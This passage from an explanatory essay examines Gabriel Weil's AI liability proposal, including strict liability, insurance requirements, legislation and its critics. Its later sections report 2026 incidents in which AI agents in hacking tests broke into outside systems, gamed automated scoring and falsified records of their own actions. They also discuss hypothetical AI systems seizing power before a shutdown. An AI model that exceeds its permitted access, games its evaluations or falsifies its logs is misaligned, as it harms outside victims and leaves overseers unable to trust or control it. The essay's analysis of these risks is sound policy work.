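Weil told Filan that legislatures "almost never" make liability easier to establish. Tort reform usually makes lawsuits harder, and the statutes that created wrongful-death claims are among the few exceptions. Several state legislators also told Weil that they were afraid of opposing the technology industry. Courts have been more even-handed. For example, some have adopted market-share liability, which lets a victim who cannot tell whose product hurt her recover from each manufacturer according to its share of sales.

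Weil hoped that if the public became alarmed enough for politicians to consider banning advanced AI systems, a law making companies pay for the harm they caused would look moderate. He wanted the plan to be ready by then.

### The dispute over strict liability

Some people who share Weil's fear of catastrophe think he has chosen the wrong rule. Critics on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that it was unfair to make a company pay if it had acted in good faith and taken every reasonable step. They would keep liability based on fault but make the company prove that it had been careful. They also doubted that the law should treat AI like dynamite, which everyone agrees is dangerous. Experts disagree about whether AI could cause a global catastrophe, and it has not yet caused one.

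The critics wrote that "even Gabriel Weil accepts" that advanced AI was "super unlikely" to fit the legal definition of an abnormally dangerous activity. Weil objected that this misdescribed his view. He expects judges to decide that it doesn't fit if they apply the existing rules mechanically, but he thinks judges who understood the risk should decide that it does. Weil and the critics made similar predictions about the courts but disagreed about what the courts should do.

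The critics' alternative would solve much of the participants' problem of proof. But a company could still avoid liability by showing that it had followed the best known safety practices, even if these were inadequate. Weil prefers strict liability because the company would otherwise have little reason to develop better practices or to wait until someone else did.

Geistfeld (2026) points out in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that many accident victims already have health insurance. If an AI company must also insure against their injuries, it will raise its prices, and the public will pay for two policies that cover the same hospital bill. Even if strict liability made AI safer, people would be worse off if the extra insurance cost more than the extra safety was worth. This is a serious objection to strict liability for everyday accidents, but a weaker one for the risks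 that concern Weil most, because health insurance doesn't cover the collapse of society and a stranger hurt by an AI system may never have bought the product.

Abraham and Sharkey argue in *Untangling AI Liability* (2026) that existing law can handle many AI cases with little change. Courts often don't need to know what happened inside a system, because they can ask whether the company behaved reasonably or whether the design was defective. Abraham and Sharkey draw on cases about self-driving cars and chatbots, and would apply negligence, product liability, strict liability or special legislation depending on the use and the harm. Weil could accept this approach, since he wants strict liability mainly for systems whose abilities and goals nobody can predict. But although a court can compare a self-driving car with a competent driver, it has no such comparison for a system that can do things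 no person can.

Porcaro, who teaches law at Duke, thinks the most advanced systems already fit the doctrine. In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (2026), he relies on the companies' own account that their models are getting better at hacking and that their safeguards will never be perfect. He wrote it after OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations' computers in July 2026. He admits the argument "isn't a slam-dunk," because courts have traditionally applied the doctrine to physical injury and property damage, and the agents mostly took data. The clinical trial would be an easier case, because its victims fell ill.

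### Bills and hearings in 2025 and 2026

Weil helped design a Rhode Island bill, SB 358, that would enact part of the first step of his plan. One of its sponsors, Senator Victoria Gu, told What's Up Newp (2025) that it dealt with harm the user never intended. Weil gives the example of a user who asks an AI system to start a profitable internet business, and the system does so by stealing people's identities and hiding the evidence. A victim would have to prove that the system's conduct would be a tort if a human did it, and that neither the user nor any company that modified the system intended or could have foreseen that conduct. The original developer would then have to pay.

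Some torts depend on what the wrongdoer was thinking, so the bill would let a court assume that the system had the intention a human would have had in acting the same way. The House version, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *H 5224* (2025), would stop developers from arguing that AI systems cannot have mental states. It would also excuse a developer whose system met the standard of care for a human doing the same job, which makes it less strict than the rule for dynamite. The participants whom the system lied to would probably win, since a human recruiter who lied to them would be liable. Those who received the wrong dose would lose if a careful human could have made the same mistake.

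A Senate committee held the bill, SB 358, for further study in March 2025 (FastDemocracy, 2025), and a new House version had the same result a year later (BillTrack50, 2026).

Other proposals would protect developers. In 2025 the US House of Representatives included a ten-year moratorium on many state AI regulations in its budget bill, but the Senate removed it. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes letting developers volunteer for inspection by private bodies under government supervision. Developers that met a high standard of care would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. The company in the clinical trial would still be liable, because no customer misused anything. But a certified company whose model helped a terrorist make a virus could be protected, and Weil wants companies to pay for that risk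 too.

Congress took up liability after the 2026 break-ins. On 30 September, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, chaired a hearing on rogue AI agents and summed up his view as "if you break it, you pay for it" (Liu 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). His bill is narrower than the strict liability his words suggest. The AI Agent Accountability Act, introduced with the Democrat Chris Murphy, would amend the main federal law against hacking. According to 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, developers would face civil and criminal liability if they lacked reasonable safeguards and knew, or should have known, that their agents could hack. Operators would be liable if they knew their agents would recklessly cause damage.

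The bill would give victims a negligence claim against developers. Negligence may be easier to prove for hacking than for the clinical trial, because engineers already know some ways to keep a system off the internet during testing. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, asked the senators to go further and make developers strictly liable, as Weil wants. He also warned that hacking laws can require proof of intent, a standard designed for human criminals. But most Republicans on the panel stressed competition with China, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026), and President Trump had just obtained what he called "morally binding" voluntary commitments from the companies.

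A week later, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed the CLAIM Act. It would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Third parties are the people Weil most wants the law to protect. As sponsors and reporters describe them, all three American bills deal with harm that has already happened, and none would allow punitive damages for risking a catastrophe that did not occur.

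The European Union is divided over whether to legislate on AI liability. In 2022, the European Commission proposed a directive that would have kept liability based on fault but made fault easier to prove. It withdrew the proposal in 2025. In October 2026, Socialists and Greens in the European Parliament called for new liability rules, while a leading centre-right member said that the existing AI Act was enough, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*. The Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak wants a law that covers testing and development as well as products on sale. Such a law would cover training, as Weil wants, but most European legal systems do not award punitive damages.

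## How AI companies and insurers would respond

On AXRP, Weil described the decision he most wants to influence. In his example, OpenAI has trained a new model, and pre-release tests show dangerous capabilities and signs that the model has goals its developers did not intend. The cheapest response is some extra training on human feedback to remove the particular misbehaviour the testers noticed. Weil thinks this would almost certainly leave the underlying problem unsolved. For more money, OpenAI could return to a slightly earlier version and retrain it. It could also go back further and use adversarial training, in which developers look for inputs that make the model fail and train it to handle them. The most expensive option is to wait until researchers have better methods.

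Weil did not put prices on these options, so the figures below are invented. They are based on the assumptions that a catastrophe would do $1 trillion of harm and that the company expects to pay, on average, the full cost of the risk it takes.

| Response | Cost of the response | Remaining chance of catastrophe | Expected punitive damages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train away the symptom | $1 million | 0.2% | $2 billion | $2.001 billion |
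| Retrain from a slightly earlier version | $50 million | 0.15% | $1.5 billion | $1.55 billion |
| Go back further and add adversarial training | $300 million | 0.05% | $500 million | $800 million |
| Wait for better methods | $1 billion | 0.01% | $100 million | $1.1 billion |

Without liability, the company considers only what each response costs to carry out, so it trains away the symptom. Liability makes adversarial training the cheapest response overall. If the catastrophe would do $5 trillion of harm, waiting would be cheaper, at a total of $1.5 billion against $2.8 billion for adversarial training. If removing the symptom also prevented every lawsuit, the total cost of that response would fall to $1 million, and the company would choose it even with liability.

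People inside AI companies already argue about how cautious to be. Weil wants liability to give the more cautious ones an argument that works on colleagues who care only about profit. He doubts that good intentions are enough. People worried about AI risk founded OpenAI, which critics now accuse of moving too fast. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, and Weil recalled statements that the company would not try to push AI capabilities forward. Anthropic then released Claude 3, with claims that it outperformed every earlier model.

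A developer might also pass the cost of liability on to its customers. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a company that charges other businesses to build products on its AI model. In the model, making that company liable for accidents changes nobody's profits or spending on safety, because the company raises its fees. The damages Weil proposes would be harder to pass on because they depend on how much risk a particular developer took, so a reckless developer would have to charge more than a careful rival.

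### Executives who dismiss the risk

Filan asked how much of the danger comes from companies ignoring harm to other people, which liability can correct, and how much comes from companies misjudging the risk, which it cannot. Weil called this a fair criticism and cited Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who he said did not really believe in existential risk.

Weil would require AI companies to carry liability insurance. A regulator would test a system for dangerous capabilities, estimate the worst harm it could do and set the required amount of cover to match. The company would then have to find an insurer, which would run its own tests before quoting a premium. If the company could not get a policy it could afford, it could not release the system. Weil suggested a similar rule could apply before a company trains its next model.

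If the regulator requires $10 billion of cover to release an AI system, and the insurer sees a 1% chance of paying it all, its expected claims are $100 million, so it might charge $150 million. A company that expects to earn $1 billion from the release will pay. If the insurer puts the chance at 15%, its expected claims alone are $1.5 billion, and the company will drop the release. An executive who puts the chance at one in a million will think both premiums absurd, but the premium depends on the insurer's estimate. Weil trusts this process more than a licence that officials either grant or refuse, because it weighs a system's danger against its value.

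The law could instead let a company show that it has enough capital of its own, as under the minimum asset requirements on Shavell's list. That would help victims get paid, but it would return the decision to the executive who dismisses the risk.

Insurance would not help if a developer and its insurer both had good reason to think a system was safe and it killed everyone anyway. Weil said that no policy short of an outright ban would prevent this, and that it was too much to expect of other policies.

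### Whether insurers could price the risk

Insurers usually rely on past claims, and there are none for an AI catastrophe. Insurance can also make a company less careful because someone else will pay, which economists call moral hazard. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Cristian Trout, who works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, asks when insurers do enough to outweigh moral hazard. Insurers can charge careless customers more, leave them with part of each loss, inspect them, refuse cover or pay for safety research. But critics have found insurers that underpriced risks to win business, and others that encouraged customers to comply superficially or hide information.

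Trout thinks insurers can do the most good where an accident would be catastrophic and would hurt outsiders, because customers put less pressure on companies to prevent such accidents and executives are especially prone to misjudge them. These are the risks that worry Weil. But Trout doesn't expect a suitable market to appear by itself. He recommends requiring insurance only for catastrophic risks, in a way that encourages the major developers to form one specialized insurer, ideally a mutual, owned by its customers. He would bar a developer from using an insurer that it alone owns.

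His case for a single insurer reveals a gap in Weil's answer to Filan. If several insurers compete, an overconfident AI company will buy from the one that most underestimates the danger, so the winner's curse affects the choice of insurer as well as the decision to release an AI system.

An insurer also has limited reason to care about the worst outcomes. If it sells $10 billion of cover, it loses $10 billion whether an accident does $10 billion or $10 trillion of damage, and it pays nothing if humanity goes extinct. It would have a financial reason to care about extinction only if its policy covered punitive damages for near misses, so the insurance requirement cannot replace those damages.

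### Making the government or the industry pay

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, had already made four objections to Weil's punitive damages. First, such damages have no precedent, might violate due process and would require a change to all of tort law. Second, harms that correlate with uninsurable risk may be hard to find. Third, courts would estimate the correlation inconsistently and without all the available information. Fourth, the signal to companies would be so indirect and noisy that they might consider good lawyers a more reliable investment than safety. Weil's reply that only the average award matters does not answer the last objection, because good lawyers can lower the average without making any system safer.

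Trout would make the government the insurer of last resort. Any developer using more than a certain amount of computing power would pay a fee for each training run, based on the estimated risk. The estimates would come from a regular survey of experts, including the developers. To encourage honesty, the government would pay a bonus for answers that turn out to be more common than the respondents predicted. For example, if respondents expect 5% of experts to put a certain risk at one in 1,000 but 10% do, that 10% would earn a bonus. Developers would still want to understate the risk, so the government could ignore a developer's own answer when setting its fee.

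The fees would help pay for safety research, with larger subsidies for projects that several developers support. Under the usual formula for this kind of funding, a project that receives $1 million from each of four developers ends up with $16 million, while one that receives $4 million from a single developer gets no subsidy.

This plan does not depend on a near miss, a lawsuit or a jury, but someone must still estimate the chance of catastrophe before anyone has seen how the system fails. Trout's sample survey question is about the risk from a model trained with a given amount of computing power. If the fee depended only on that, a careful company would pay as much as a careless one, which is Weil's objection to taxing AI systems by size. Setting a separate fee for each company would solve this, but the experts would need to know a lot about each company's precautions. Trout also acknowledges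 that the survey and funding methods need more testing, and that no government could pay compensation after extinction.

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman 2025), published in Lawfare, proposes that when the company responsible for a harm cannot pay in full, other frontier AI companies cover the rest, with riskier companies paying a larger share. Friedman expects this would lead companies to monitor one another, share safety tools and agree to outside audits. To limit moral hazard, the responsible company would have to spend everything it has first, though he worries that this could destroy a company on the verge of a safety breakthrough. The scheme works only if courts hold someone liable in the first place, so it would supplement Weil's reforms. It would estimate riskiness from figures such as computing power and revenue, which reflect a company's size more than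 how careful it is.

A model by Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, suggests that making AI companies pay for all the harm they cause is not always best. Its abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Gans on Liability and Pricing of Dual-Use AI* (2026). In the model, an AI company sells the same service to ordinary businesses, attackers and the attackers' targets. Liability raises the price, so attackers and defenders both make less effort. This saves resources without changing how often attacks succeed, but some ordinary businesses stop buying. Targets that expect compensation also defend themselves less. If one company has a monopoly and access for cybersecurity is fixed, partial liability can be best, but full liability never is when the service is worth providing.

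The result changes when safeguards can stop attackers without hindering ordinary customers. Competing companies may then remove their safeguards if liability is too low, but high liability can persuade all of them to keep them. A law requiring safeguards would make liability unnecessary.

*Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence* reaches a similar conclusion about partial liability. In its model, a bank and an attacker both search the bank's software for flaws. Greater liability makes the bank search harder, but the attacker acts sooner because it expects repairs, so the bank's extra spending can cost more than it saves.

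Both models deal with people who misuse AI against targets that can defend themselves. They are a good reason for caution about full liability for ordinary hacking, but a much weaker reason to reduce liability for extinction, because nobody can avoid extinction by buying better security software.

### Whether near misses would come first

Weil's proposed punitive damages depend on a system causing a smaller harm before it causes a catastrophe. Filan worried that very capable systems might either behave well or do something terrible and get away with it. A company building such a system would not expect a near miss that could lead to punitive damages.

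Weil gave several reasons to expect something in between. A system might care only about finishing its present task and not mind getting caught afterwards. Another might try to seize power before it was able to, perhaps because it expected further training to change its goals. For example, it might scam people online to gather resources and take over its server before its operators shut it down. Even if one system gave no warning, a slightly different one might, so its developer would still have reason to be careful.

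Weil said the plan does not need many near misses, because companies respond to the damages they expect courts to award. Filan thought ten near misses would be much better than one, since some victims will not sue and juries will disagree. Weil agreed that a few would help.

Weil conceded that some kinds of catastrophe might have no corresponding near miss, and that other policies would have to deal with them. This gap could be large. If half the risk comes from failures that give no warning, an AI company pays for only half of the risk it creates. It may also have a reason to choose a design that fails without warning over one that fails early and visibly.

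### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the attack for METR in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked so that they could fool it. The investigators had far too many records to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI tools that they described as often unreliable.

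Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models broke into outside systems during hacking tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them. In the case that most concerned Anthropic, a model published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. Anthropic concluded the models had acted recklessly and reasoned in a biased way about whether their targets were real. It found no attempt to hide evidence and no goal beyond the assigned task.

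These incidents are good evidence that AI systems can cause limited harm before they cause a catastrophe, but they do not show that a more capable system would give the same warning. OpenAI's agents researched ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and the METR investigators found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated.

An insurer that relied on Anthropic's pre-release tests would also have charged too little, because those tests had not revealed misalignment as severe as the incidents did. Anthropic has since added tests for this behaviour. In a simulation of the worst incident, the model responsible took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic expects the safeguards on its released models to provide further protection. But the newer models show that a developer can make a problem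 much rarer without solving it, which makes Weil's pre-release decision difficult.

### Who could sue over Hugging Face

Hugging Face could try to recover what it spent investigating the attack and repairing its systems. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, has no plans to sue, according to the Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*. Customers and partners might sue if the attack exposed their data. Legal IT Insider's *The five-day gap* reported that when the companies disclosed the attack, Hugging Face had checked that the software it distributes was clean but was still assessing whether the attackers had reached customer or partner data.

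Anyone who did sue would have trouble using the main federal hacking law because it requires intent, and no human at OpenAI intended the attack, as Mondaq's *When AI Becomes the Hacker* points out. A negligence claim looks more promising. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, compared such cases to a self-driving car that runs a red light, where a court can reasonably infer fault from what happened without examining the car's data.

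Under Weil's plan, the size of the award would depend on how closely the break-in was related to a catastrophe. Hundreds of agents cooperated without permission, attacked an outside company and looked for ways to falsify records, all of which could help a system escape human control. But they were mainly trying to pass a test. The award would also depend on which precaution the jury considered. Cutting off the internet during tests would prevent many break-ins but might do little to make a system safe after release. Training a system not to attack outsiders would reduce both risks. Weil's formula gives each injury a single elasticity, so the jury would have to decide which of these precautions the company was likely to take.

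Delangue's decision also shows that the victim of a near miss might not sue. The prospect of a $2 billion award might persuade a victim to sue, but it might also lead to a private settlement.

California could sue OpenAI whether or not Hugging Face did, and its attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed suit in San Francisco on 16 November 2026. The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) alleges that OpenAI created a public nuisance by endangering the public and violated California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It adds that OpenAI has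 admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices, pay civil penalties and give up any profits from the practices he calls risky (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that it has strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports.

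Like Weil's proposal, the suit addresses danger to the public, including people who have not yet been harmed. But it is not a claim for the expected cost of a catastrophe. If OpenAI loses, the judge may have to decide which safety measures the company must take, a decision that Weil wants to leave to companies. The suit also concerns tests done before release, which an insurance requirement would have covered only if it applied to training and testing as well.

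### Governments, foreign rivals and untraceable harm

Weil's plan would work less well if the government took over the AI companies. People can sue the government only when it allows them to, and Weil doubted that it would accept punitive damages. He also did not expect officials in an arms race with China to respond to the threat of a lawsuit as a private company would.

Liability could slow a race between American companies, since a reckless competitor would owe more than a careful one. Weil also saw a strong case for antitrust law to let companies share safety research and perhaps agree to slow down. Liability would be harder to enforce against foreign competitors. Someone injured in the United States might sue a foreign developer but struggle to collect if its money was elsewhere, and an American company might move abroad to put its own money out of reach. Weil told Filan that a worldwide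 ban on advanced systems would be extraordinarily hard to enforce. He granted that liability has some of the same problems, but thought it would be much easier.

Victims also have to know whom to sue. According to Mondaq, Hugging Face reported the break-in to law enforcement before anyone knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible. If nobody had traced the attack, OpenAI would have faced no lawsuit, however large the damages a court could have awarded.
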